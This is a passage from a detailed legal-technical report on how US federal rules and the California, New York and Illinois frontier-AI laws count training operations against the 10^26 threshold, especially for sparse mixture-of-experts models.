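The choice has little practical effect for the 30-billion-parameter model. Training it on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold. Even the dense-equivalent count would be 6.5 × 10^24. Its developer would need about 5,600 trillion tokens to use 10^26 operations. The parameter floor could determine whether a model was covered only if the model had few active parameters and an enormous amount of training.

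### How the trigger related to the definition

The proposed rule was also unclear about whether a model had to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model at all. In the explanation that preceded the rule, Commerce wrote that a "dual-use foundation model training run" would trigger reporting above 10^26 operations, but the trigger itself, in section 702.7(a), covered "any AI model training run". A regulation's text normally prevails over the explanation, so a company would have had to notify Commerce of any run above the threshold, whatever the model's size or abilities.

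The definition of a dual-use foundation model mattered at the next step. After a notification, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The required topics were mostly about how dual-use foundation models were trained, who held their weights, how the company protected them, and what safety tests had found. A company whose model fell outside the definition might have had little to report on those topics. But the list was open-ended and included "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", so the bureau could still have asked about the model.

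The order is less clear about whether a model above its thresholds also had to meet its definition of a dual-use foundation model. It required reports from companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, which suggests that the definition mattered. But section 4.2(b) applied this requirement to "any model" above the thresholds, including a lower threshold for models trained mostly on biological sequences. Such models do not fit the phrases "trained on broad data" and "applicable across a wide range of contexts" well, so if they also had to meet the full definition, the lower threshold would have covered few models or none. This is a good reason to think that the thresholds applied on their own, as a quick test for models that might turn out to be dangerous.

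The counting method could also have mattered at a modest scale under the lower threshold. A biological model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 3.6 × 10^22 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^23. Its dense-equivalent count would be 3.6 × 10^23, which is above it.

### Who would have reported

Commerce first collected information through a mandatory survey. It sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Under the proposed rule, companies that had answered the survey in full would have had to report only additions and changes.

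In the September 2024 notice, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. A company could be included for its cluster alone, so the estimate doesn't show how many models were above 10^26. Commerce wrote that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", citing a survey of large models that Epoch AI had published that April. Almost no models were near 10^26, so Commerce had little immediate reason to specify how to count a sparse model's operations.

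Industry comments asked for consistency in counting compute more than for any particular method. SIIA (2024), a software and information trade association with nearly 400 members, pointed out that developers had several ways to calculate compute and urged Commerce to adopt the Frontier Model Forum's principles. CCIA also recommended drawing on them. Casper and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that they knew of no other openly available guidelines.

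Adopting the Forum's principles would have changed some results because the Forum leaves out recomputation, which would ordinarily count toward a training run "using" 10^26 operations. If a developer recomputed the whole forward pass in a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the Forum's method would count only 0.9 × 10^26. Both figures exclude idle experts, so the difference doesn't come from any special treatment of sparse models.

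The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 operations to reach would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. MIRI wanted Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, lowering them if necessary, and to ask developers about new model architectures. It still considered training compute the best measure available.

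SIIA, CCIA and MIRI don't mention mixture-of-experts models or active parameters in their comments. MIRI's proposal would still suit these models well, because a sparse design is one way to get more capability from the same number of operations. Lowering the threshold would bring more sparse models under the rule without changing how operations are counted. It would also bring in dense models trained with the same amount of compute, including less capable ones.

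The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, asked Commerce to base reporting on models' performance instead of a fixed amount of compute. Federal policy later moved toward that approach, though under a different president and with a voluntary scheme.

### What replaced the operation count

According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14148 rescinded Order 14110 in January 2025, including the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Commerce does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal, but a proposed rule imposes no duties unless it is finalised.

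Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, doesn't use operation counts, parameters or training cost. Section 3 requires agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This threshold is a level of ability in cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency makes the determination after consulting other officials.

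President Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft in May but called off the signing. That draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, has the same benchmark and decision-maker and also has no operation count. The main difference is that developers would voluntarily give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, compared with up to 30 days in the signed order.

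Under the 2026 order, a sparse model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could be a covered frontier model while a dense model trained with 2 × 10^26 is not, if the sparse model did better on the cyber tests. The order doesn't prevent agencies from using training compute informally to decide which models to test first, and they might still do so.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected the classified benchmarks to create more uncertainty about which models the term covers. Developers can't run these secret tests on their own models, whereas they can work out an operation count from their own records. The order therefore calls for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.

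## How did the January 2025 export control on model weights define an operation?

The export control on model weights gave companies more detailed counting instructions than the executive order or the proposed reporting rule. It included a worked example that used 6ND for a dense layer, but it did not mention experts or routing. The developer of a mixture-of-experts model therefore had to decide whether N meant the parameters used on each token or all of the model's learned parameters.

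### What the control covered

Entry 4E091 covered the parameters of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that anyone who holds a model's parameters can more easily remove its safeguards, and that a leaked copy is hard to contain. The control didn't extend to people abroad who only used a model over the internet. BIS considered such access a good way to share the benefits while protecting the weights.

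Sending the weights to any foreign country, or transferring them within one, would have required a licence. BIS planned to presume approval of licences for 18 listed partners, such as Japan and Germany, and denial for everywhere else. An exception would have allowed exports without a licence to most parts of the world if the recipient was headquartered in the United States or a listed partner and met certain security conditions. The control also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips subject to US export rules, so foreign developers of sparse models faced the same question of how to count operations.

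BIS called the number of operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It described a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". That condition matters for sparse models because switching from a dense architecture to a mixture of experts can improve a model without adding operations.

The explanation refers to models trained on "more than" 10^26 operations, while the entry covers "10^26 or more". The entry is the binding text, and the difference would affect only a model trained on exactly 10^26 operations.

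### The formula in Technical Note 2

Technical Note 2 to the entry defined operations as the "mathematical operations used for pre-training and any subsequent training", such as fine-tuning. It excluded collecting and curating data. The definition made clear that operations from all stages of a model's training are added together, which the proposed reporting rule had left unclear.

The count had to cover the operations "required to perform all steps" of training. These included the forward and backward passes "for all relevant layers, pooling, and convolutions, regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations".

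BIS then worked out 6ND for a single densely connected layer with I inputs and O outputs, which has N = I × O learned parameters.

For the toy layer from the first section, with its router and eight experts, N could be either the 2,004,000 parameters the layer uses on each token or all 8,004,000 of its learned parameters. The first value gives about 12 million operations per token, and the second gives about 48 million.

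### The case for counting every learned parameter

BIS described N as the number of "learned parameters". Training changes the parameters of every expert in a mixture-of-experts model, so they all fit that description. The phrase "all relevant layers" could also include every expert, since each one affects some of the model's outputs.

The phrase "regardless of the implementation" gives rise to a subtler argument for counting all eight experts in the toy layer. The output of a mixture-of-experts layer can be written as a sum over all its experts, each multiplied by its share. In the toy layer, experts 3 and 7 had shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other six had shares of zero. Software could run all eight experts, multiply six of the outputs by zero, and get the same result as software that runs only two. Skipping the six might therefore seem a matter of implementation, which exporters were supposed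 to disregard. On that view, the layer takes 48 million operations per token even if the software runs only two experts.

### The case for counting the arithmetic performed

The word "required" is a problem for this argument, because running six of the experts isn't required if software can skip them and get the same result. The backward pass doesn't need them either, because an expert with a share of zero has no effect on the prediction error. Disregarding the implementation would then mean that a developer whose software wastefully runs all eight experts still counts only the two that the layer needs.

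The reference to pooling and convolutions is better evidence, because neither fits a count based on learned parameters. Pooling replaces a group of neighbouring values with their average or maximum, and it usually has no learned parameters. A convolution slides a small filter across an image and reuses the same parameters at each position. A filter with 9 parameters and 10,000 positions takes about 540,000 operations per image in the forward and backward passes, while six operations per learned parameter would give 54. BIS told exporters to include both, so exporters have to count the operations actually performed, even where the number of parameters is a poor guide to the total.

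The worked example supports the same conclusion. In it, BIS derives 6ND by counting the multiply-accumulates in each pass, starting with a forward pass that takes N of them. That starting point is correct for a dense layer, because every parameter takes part, but in the toy layer it is correct only if N is the number of active parameters. A developer who set N to the total parameter count would be using the formula where its first step is wrong.

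Technical Note 3, which deals with data generated by other models, says that "no actual training 'operation'" should count more than once. The word "actual" weakly suggests that operations no machine performed don't count, but the sentence is about double counting, so it can't settle the question alone.

The performed-operations count would also have been easier for cloud providers to use. BIS warned them to be careful when helping to train a covered model for a company headquartered outside the listed countries. A provider can estimate the operations performed from how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it may not know how many experts the customer's model has.

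The wording therefore supports the performed-operations count fairly strongly. The remaining case against it is mostly the same argument from purpose as under the executive order. That argument is weak here too, because BIS chose to measure capability by compute and promised to consider other measures as they became available.

The export control's phrase "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations" probably affected the treatment of recomputation more than that of routing. Developers recompute parts of the forward pass because of a hardware limitation: their chips lack the memory to store the results. On its most natural reading, the export control would have excluded these repeated operations, whereas the executive order and the proposed reporting rule would ordinarily have counted them.

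The requirement to count "all steps" includes attention's comparisons between tokens, because the model computes them even though they involve no learned parameters. The estimate 6ND, which counts six operations per parameter (N) for each training token (D), leaves these comparisons out. It would therefore have been slightly too low even with the right value of N.

### Llama 4 Behemoth on either count

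Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth shows how much could depend on the choice. Meta announced this mixture-of-experts model in April 2025 but has not released it. The reported figures are 288 billion active parameters, about two trillion total parameters and 30 trillion training tokens.

| | Performed-operations count | Dense-equivalent count |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters counted (N) | 288 billion active | about 2 trillion total |
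| Operations for 30 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Share of the 10^26 threshold | 52 percent | 360 percent |
| Tokens needed to reach 10^26 | about 58 trillion | about 8 trillion |

The token count is the least certain of these figures, because Meta gave it for the Llama 4 training data as a whole and Behemoth may have seen more or less of it. Only a large error would change either result, though. To pass the threshold, Behemoth would have needed nearly twice the reported tokens on the performed-operations count, and little more than a quarter of them on the dense-equivalent count. Adding 20 percent to the performed-operations count for attention and other omissions, as for DeepSeek-V3, gives 6.2 × 10^25, still well below the threshold. Later training would have had to add another 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 60 percent as many as pre-training, to reach 10^26.

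If BIS had enforced the control using the performed-operations count, Meta would not have needed a licence under 4E091 to send Behemoth's weights abroad. With the dense-equivalent count, it would have needed a licence or an exception for every transfer. The exclusion for published weights would not have applied, because Meta had not published them.

### Training on text from another model

Technical Note 3 could make far more difference than the choice of N. It covered developers who put most of the computation into one model and then use that model's output to train another.

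The note applied when more than ten percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data that a single other model had generated. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add all the operations used to train that model.

For example, a student model with 300 billion total parameters, 20 billion of them active, would take 2.4 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. A closed teacher, a dense model with 500 billion parameters, would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train on 40 trillion tokens. If the teacher generated 15 percent of the student's training text, or 3 trillion tokens, that would have taken about 3 × 10^24 more operations, at two per parameter per token.

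| Source of the student's training text | What counts | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent from the closed teacher | The student's own training | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 15 percent from the teacher, if its weights were published | Also the generation of the text | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| 15 percent from the closed teacher | Also the teacher's training | 1.25 × 10^26 |

The student's own training used only 2.4 percent of the threshold, but including the closed teacher's training would have brought the student under the control. Counting all the student's experts would not have been enough on its own, because the total would be only 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If the teacher were a mixture-of-experts model that used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters on each token, the student's total would also be below the threshold, at about 1.5 × 10^25 when counting only the operations performed.

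A developer could have avoided counting the teacher's training operations by keeping the teacher's share at or below 10 percent, or by using published text. Splitting the work among several teachers was less certain to succeed. If several closed models together generated the data for more than 10 percent of the training, the developer had to count the training operations of whichever model had used the most. The note didn't make clear whether two teachers with 6 percent each would trigger this rule. BIS treated checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of a model as the same model, so a developer couldn't get under the limit by switching between versions of one teacher.

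Companies that trained on another firm's output would have had trouble counting the operations used to train that firm's model, because developers of closed models often keep the number secret. The note gave no method for estimating it.

It was also unclear whether the note covered distillation in which the student reads ordinary text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next token. These probabilities are data that the teacher generated, so a cautious exporter would have counted the teacher. But BIS may have meant only generated text.

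The same note could apply to reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own attempts at tasks, which are unpublished and come from its earlier checkpoints. If these attempts accounted for more than ten percent of the training operations, the computation used to generate them also counted. Because of the ban on double counting, the model's earlier training counted only once. Below ten percent, a developer would have had to decide whether generating the attempts was one of the "steps" in Technical Note 2, and it probably was.

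### Published weights and models derived from them

The control excluded any model whose weights were published. BIS judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Publishing the weights of even a very large sparse model would therefore have exempted it from the control.

The control also did not apply to a company that privately trained a published model further, as long as the additional training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference number, whichever was higher. The reference number appears to be the one in the exclusion discussed below, which is the number of operations needed to match the best published model. The percentage would have mattered only if that number rose above 10^26, because 25 percent of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25.

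BIS gave the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25 operations in its explanation, but the entry sets it at 2.5 × 10^25, and the entry's figure prevails. A company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 would have been over the limit in the explanation but under the one in the entry.

When only performed operations were counted, the limit left a lot of room for further training of sparse models. A company would have had to train DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are published, on about 113 trillion more tokens to use 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Even then, the total would have been far below 10^26, so the model wouldn't have needed the exclusion.

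Under the dense-equivalent count, further training of DeepSeek-V3 could realistically have produced a controlled model. Training on another 11 trillion tokens would count as 4.4 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the limit for derived models and brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26. The machines would have performed only about 2.4 × 10^24 additional operations.

### Closed models no better than published ones

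BIS meant the last exclusion for closed models that had fallen behind the best published model. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model's weights if a more powerful model was free to download.

The January 2025 export control entry excluded a closed model if its training used fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model with the most efficient published training methods. A match would be judged on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. Exporters could rely on guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify a particular model.

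This exclusion could have an effect only if matching the best published model took more than 10^26 operations, because the control already left out closed models trained with fewer. If a match took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, for example, the exclusion would exempt closed models trained with between 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26.

In January 2025 BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the methods behind the best published model were also published, matching it took fewer than 10^26 operations, so the exclusion had no effect when the rule came out. Efficient sparse models tended to keep the exclusion from having any effect. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, even with attention and recomputation included. If it were the best published model, the exclusion would apply only to closed models trained with less than about one twenty-fifth of the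 threshold, and none of those needed a licence.

The exclusion could still have taken effect if a developer released a strong model's weights but kept its training methods secret. Suppose the developer used 5 × 10^25 operations, but everyone else, working from published methods, would need 1.2 × 10^26 to match the result. The relevant number would then be 1.2 × 10^26.

The order of publication also mattered, because BIS specified that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". If the best published model was a dense one that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to match, the number would have stayed there even after someone published a sparse design that matched it with 2 × 10^25, so exporters would have kept an exclusion they already relied on. But if the sparse design had come first, the number might never have passed 10^26.

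This result conflicts with the purpose BIS gave. A closed dense model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations might perform worse than a published sparse model trained with 4 × 10^24, in which case, by BIS's reasoning, no adversary would have an incentive to steal it. Its developer would still have needed a licence, because the entry compared numbers of operations and the closed model had used more. A direct comparison of benchmark scores would have avoided this.

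The dense-equivalent count would have broadened the exclusion in some cases, since the entry used the word "operations" in both the control and the exclusion. For DeepSeek-V3, the number would rise only to 6 × 10^25. But if Meta had published a model of Behemoth's size and training, and no published method could match it with fewer operations on that count, the number would be 3.6 × 10^26. In that case, the dense-equivalent count would have brought more sparse models under the control but released some closed models it already covered.

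### From non-enforcement to withdrawal

No company had to test these readings in practice. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply. Days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The announcement left entry 4E091 in the regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Congress should have had a chance to review the non-enforcement policy. On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that the policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only using its enforcement discretion.

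Commerce sent the White House a final rule on 26 February 2026, under a plan to rescind parts of the January 2025 framework, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came only with the rule of 19 November 2026.

The November rule has no replacement for the operation count. Its main new test applies to data centres that provide computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is an aggregate "total processing performance" of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster. This measures the chips' capacity, so the threshold is the same whether the customer trains a sparse model or a dense one.

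### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, while 4E091 was still formally in effect, Commerce used a separate letter to require Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable AI models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) both call the step unprecedented.

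The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology. The letter didn't rely on 4E091 and named Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, so the number of operations used to train them was irrelevant.

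Harvard Law Review considers a listed category such as 4E091 an unlikely basis for the letter, because BIS had rescinded the January 2025 rule that May. That misstates the entry's status, since GAO had found a month before the letter that the rule was still in effect. More importantly, 4E091 was too narrow for what Commerce wanted. It covered weights, while the letter also restricted people who only sent prompts to the models and received answers. The letter also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, whereas the 2025 rule let foreign staff of US companies access weights inside the country without a licence.

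It is doubtful that the powers Commerce did cite covered such access. BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export, provided they couldn't download it and received no code or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

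## What do the California and New York laws say about counting?

With the export control gone, the 10^26 threshold remains only in state law. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in almost identical words. Their definitions count operations from later stages of training as well as the first, a point that Commerce's proposed reporting rule left unclear. But none of the three laws includes a counting method, so whether a sparse model's idle experts count depends on the ordinary meaning of a few words.

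### California's definition

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.11(i)). Under the definition's second paragraph, the total includes computing for the first training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

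To count as a foundation model, a model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The definition sets no minimum number of parameters, so the executive order's ambiguity between total and active parameters doesn't arise.

The threshold phrase comes almost word for word from the order, but the section omits the order's definition of an operation. It also lacks Commerce's note that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, and has nothing like the worked example in the export control. It doesn't mention experts, routing, sparsity, number formats or recomputation.

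A developer who wants a lower count could argue that a multiply-accumulate is one operation because many chips carry it out as a single instruction. The argument is weak because courts usually give a technical term the meaning it has in its field, and Commerce had already described two operations as the industry convention.

### Do idle experts use computing power?

The statute measures computing power in operations, and an expert performs none on a token that passes through other experts. Someone could argue for counting idle experts because "computing power" can also mean capacity, as when people compare two chips, and a developer "uses" all the hardware that holds the experts, including idle ones. But for DeepSeek-V3, the dense-equivalent count exceeds even what the chips could have performed in the time they ran, so it would be odd to call that count the computing power used in training.

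SB 53 also defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, which describes every expert's parameters. The law uses the term in its provisions on cybersecurity and on stolen or altered weights, but not in the threshold that defines a frontier model. Legislators could have used it there if they had wanted to measure a model's size.

The best argument for the dense-equivalent count again rests on the law's purpose. In its findings, the Legislature wrote that the law should track the frontier of AI research and warn the public about risks from the "very most advanced" systems. A sparse model can be among those systems even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. However, the Legislature also acknowledged in the findings that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation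 may be needed at that time". It expected the definition to miss some dangerous models and planned to deal with them by changing the law, so it is hard to justify stretching the existing words to cover them.

Counting the operations actually performed is therefore the better reading of the California law, and the case for it is at least as strong as it was under the export control.

### Later training and generated text

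Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion active parameters on about 33 trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10^25 operations. The developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model generates 15 trillion tokens of attempts at various tasks and is trained on the better half of them.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations per token | Operations |
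|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 33.3 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating attempts | 15 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Training on half of the attempts | 7.5 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Total | | | 1.1 × 10^26 |

Pre-training alone comes to 80 percent of the threshold. Adding both parts of the reinforcement learning brings the model to 110 percent, so it is a frontier model. If the developer could leave out the text generation, the total would be 9.8 × 10^25, just under the threshold. With the same totals for pre-training and reinforcement learning, leaving out generation would bring the model below the threshold whenever the developer discards more than a third of the attempts.

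The second paragraph covers "computing for" reinforcement learning, which is broader than computing that adjusts parameters. Generating text doesn't change any parameters, so it isn't training in the narrow sense, but it counts here because reinforcement learning can't take place without attempts to score. Discarded attempts count too, since the developer had to generate and score them to find the ones worth keeping.

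By the same reasoning, the count should include the operations of a second model that grades the attempts. Read literally, the laws also count integer operations on ordinary processors, such as those that run tests on code the model has written, but these add little to the total. A hundred thousand processor cores, each performing ten billion operations per second for a month, would add about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of those used for reinforcement learning in the example.

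The compute used to generate text for another model's pre-training is harder to classify. It might be "computing for the original training run", but it might also be data preparation, which people usually treat as a separate activity. BIS needed a technical note to include this compute in the export control's count, and California has no equivalent note.

Recomputation probably counts, because the repeated forward passes are computing done for the training run. If the developer in the example had recomputed the whole forward pass during pre-training, that stage alone would have taken about 1.07 × 10^26 operations. The Frontier Model Forum's method leaves recomputation out, so a developer who relied on that method in California would be taking a risk. The statutory wording also seems broad enough to include work repeated after a crash, although the lost steps contributed nothing to the finished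 model.

The second paragraph also helps with models built from earlier ones, whether developers combine separately trained models as experts or copy the blocks of a trained dense model to give the experts their starting values. In the earlier example of eight models and a final joint stage, the sum of 1.3 × 10^26 should count. The phrase "a preceding foundation model" is singular, which leaves a little room for argument. But the paragraph only lists what the quantity "shall include", and the combined model's parameters got their values from all nine rounds of training.

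### Who has to do the counting

SB 53's duties fall on frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to meet the 10^26 specification. A developer who plans both stages of the 1.1 × 10^26 model from the start therefore becomes a frontier developer when pre-training begins. A developer who plans to stop at 8 × 10^25 and later decides to add reinforcement learning becomes one only after that decision.

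The words "the person has used" protect companies that adapt other people's models. The small company in the earlier example uses 10^22 operations of its own to fine-tune a published model that is already above the threshold. It ends up with a frontier model but isn't a frontier developer.

This protection seems to leave a gap. If one company trains and publishes a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model is above the threshold. But neither company used more than 10^26 operations, so on the most natural reading, nobody is a frontier developer of that model. The gap is narrower in New York, which defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that agreed to divide the training could count as one person. California's section has no such definition.

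A separate test applies to new versions of a frontier model. A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a "substantially modified version", but no set number of operations makes a modification substantial. Large developers have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether one is. A change that takes very few operations could therefore require a new report if it alters the model enough.

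### What New York changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, repealed and replaced the whole article.

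The New York State Senate's two bill texts, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and *S. 8828*, differ as follows.

| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | "artificial intelligence model" | "foundation model" |
| Quantity | "greater than 10^26 computational operations" | "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations |
| Kinds of operation | "(e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" | "integer or floating-point operations" |
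| Later training | Not mentioned | Counts with the original run |
| Distilled models | A separate route into the definition | Not mentioned |
| Idle experts, active parameters | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

New York's amended definition matches California's, so the same arguments apply to idle experts and generated text. The amendment made the law more specific about later training but not about how to count compute.

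Dropping "e.g." from the definition barely changes the count. The first version gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples, so other steps might also have counted as "computational operations", such as a router comparing its scores to find the highest. In DeepSeek-V3, the routers produce at most about 16,000 scores per token across all layers, while training takes around 250 billion operations per token.

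The new paragraph on later training matters more, because it rules out an argument that developers could have made under the original bill. The phrase "trained using" more than 10^26 operations would most naturally have included every stage of training, as under Executive Order 14110. But the bill also based its cost test on compute used in the "final training run", so a developer could have argued that the operation count covered only that run. That argument might have kept the model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of later training below the threshold.

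The change from "artificial intelligence model" to "foundation model" excludes specialised systems from the law. A model trained only on protein sequences might have met the first definition if its training used enough operations and cost enough, but it would be unlikely to meet the second definition's requirement of "generality of output".

The amendment removed the distillation clause and the definition of knowledge distillation. The clause had covered some models made by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model, subject to a dollar threshold, even if the student model's own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

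That definition would have been ambiguous for sparse models anyway, because it described distillation as using a "larger" model to train a "smaller" one with similar abilities without specifying how to measure size. Suppose a dense teacher has 500 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts student has 700 billion in total, with 30 billion active. The student is larger by total parameters but much smaller by active ones, so its developer could have used the total to argue that no distillation took place.

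The new paragraph probably doesn't bring distilled models back in by treating the teacher as the "preceding foundation model". It concerns modifications that a developer applies to a model, and training a student doesn't modify the teacher. The legislature also repealed an express clause on distillation, which counts against reading one into the replacement. Under the amended RAISE Act, the teacher's own training therefore doesn't count, and the student in the export-control example would remain far below the threshold. The new paragraph would apply if the developer made the student by cutting parts out of the teacher and training what was left, because that does modify the earlier model.

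Summaries of the New York law can be outdated, so it helps to check both their date and the text they are based on. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (July 2026) still attributes a compute-cost requirement of more than $100 million to New York, four months after the governor signed the amendment that removed it.

### Illinois

Illinois SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definition of a frontier model, including the sentence on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and also has no counting method. Its definition of a frontier developer is shorter and lacks the phrase "the person has used", so it protects companies that fine-tune other people's models a little less clearly. But it still refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the specification, and a company that adds 10^22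 operations hasn't used that much.

### Who can clarify or change the count

In California, the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions, but only the Legislature can make them. Section 22757.14 of the code, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the department to assess recent developments each year and advise whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

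The department must consider several things that bear on sparse models. It must look at similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. It should also prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers find out early whether the law will cover them.

There is little federal law left to align with. Executive Order 14409 relies on classified tests of cyber abilities, which outsiders can't verify and developers can't run before training. An operation count is easier to verify and to calculate in advance. A developer can calculate 6ND with active parameters from its plans, although the length of a reinforcement-learning stage may depend on how well it goes. The dense-equivalent count would be just as easy to calculate, but no easier for outsiders to check. For a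 published model, outsiders can work out both total and active parameters from the files, but they still need the developer to disclose the number of tokens. For a closed model, they usually have none of these figures, though they may be able to estimate the number of operations from the chips used and the training time.

New York's regulator has more power to clarify the count. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office could adopt the two-operation convention or specify whether recomputation and generated text count. A rule requiring developers to count idle experts would be harder to defend, because the statute refers to the computing power used in training. The office can't change the 10^26 threshold by regulation, because the number is in the statute, but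 it can recommend changes to the legislature in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

The office can also gather information through registration, since large frontier developers (those with revenue above $500 million) have to file a disclosure statement containing whatever information the office requires. The office could ask for each model's operation count and how the developer calculated it. It will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which developers consider themselves covered, though not necessarily for which models.

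Illinois requires its emergency management agency to include any recommended updates in its annual reports starting in 2029. A bill that Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced in February 2026, also called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have had the state's Department of Innovation and Technology review definitions, much as in California.

### Guidance by December 2026

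None of the three states appears to have published instructions on counting operations as of early December 2026.

California's most recent proposals don't address how to count training operations. On 18 November the governor announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdowns and limits on AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement calls for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. If the Legislature adopted such standards without an operation threshold, fewer duties would depend on the count.

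A week earlier, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, listed the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that would shape California's policy for years. The Department of Technology's recommendations are the obvious place for it to address that choice, and it could address the treatment of sparse models there too.

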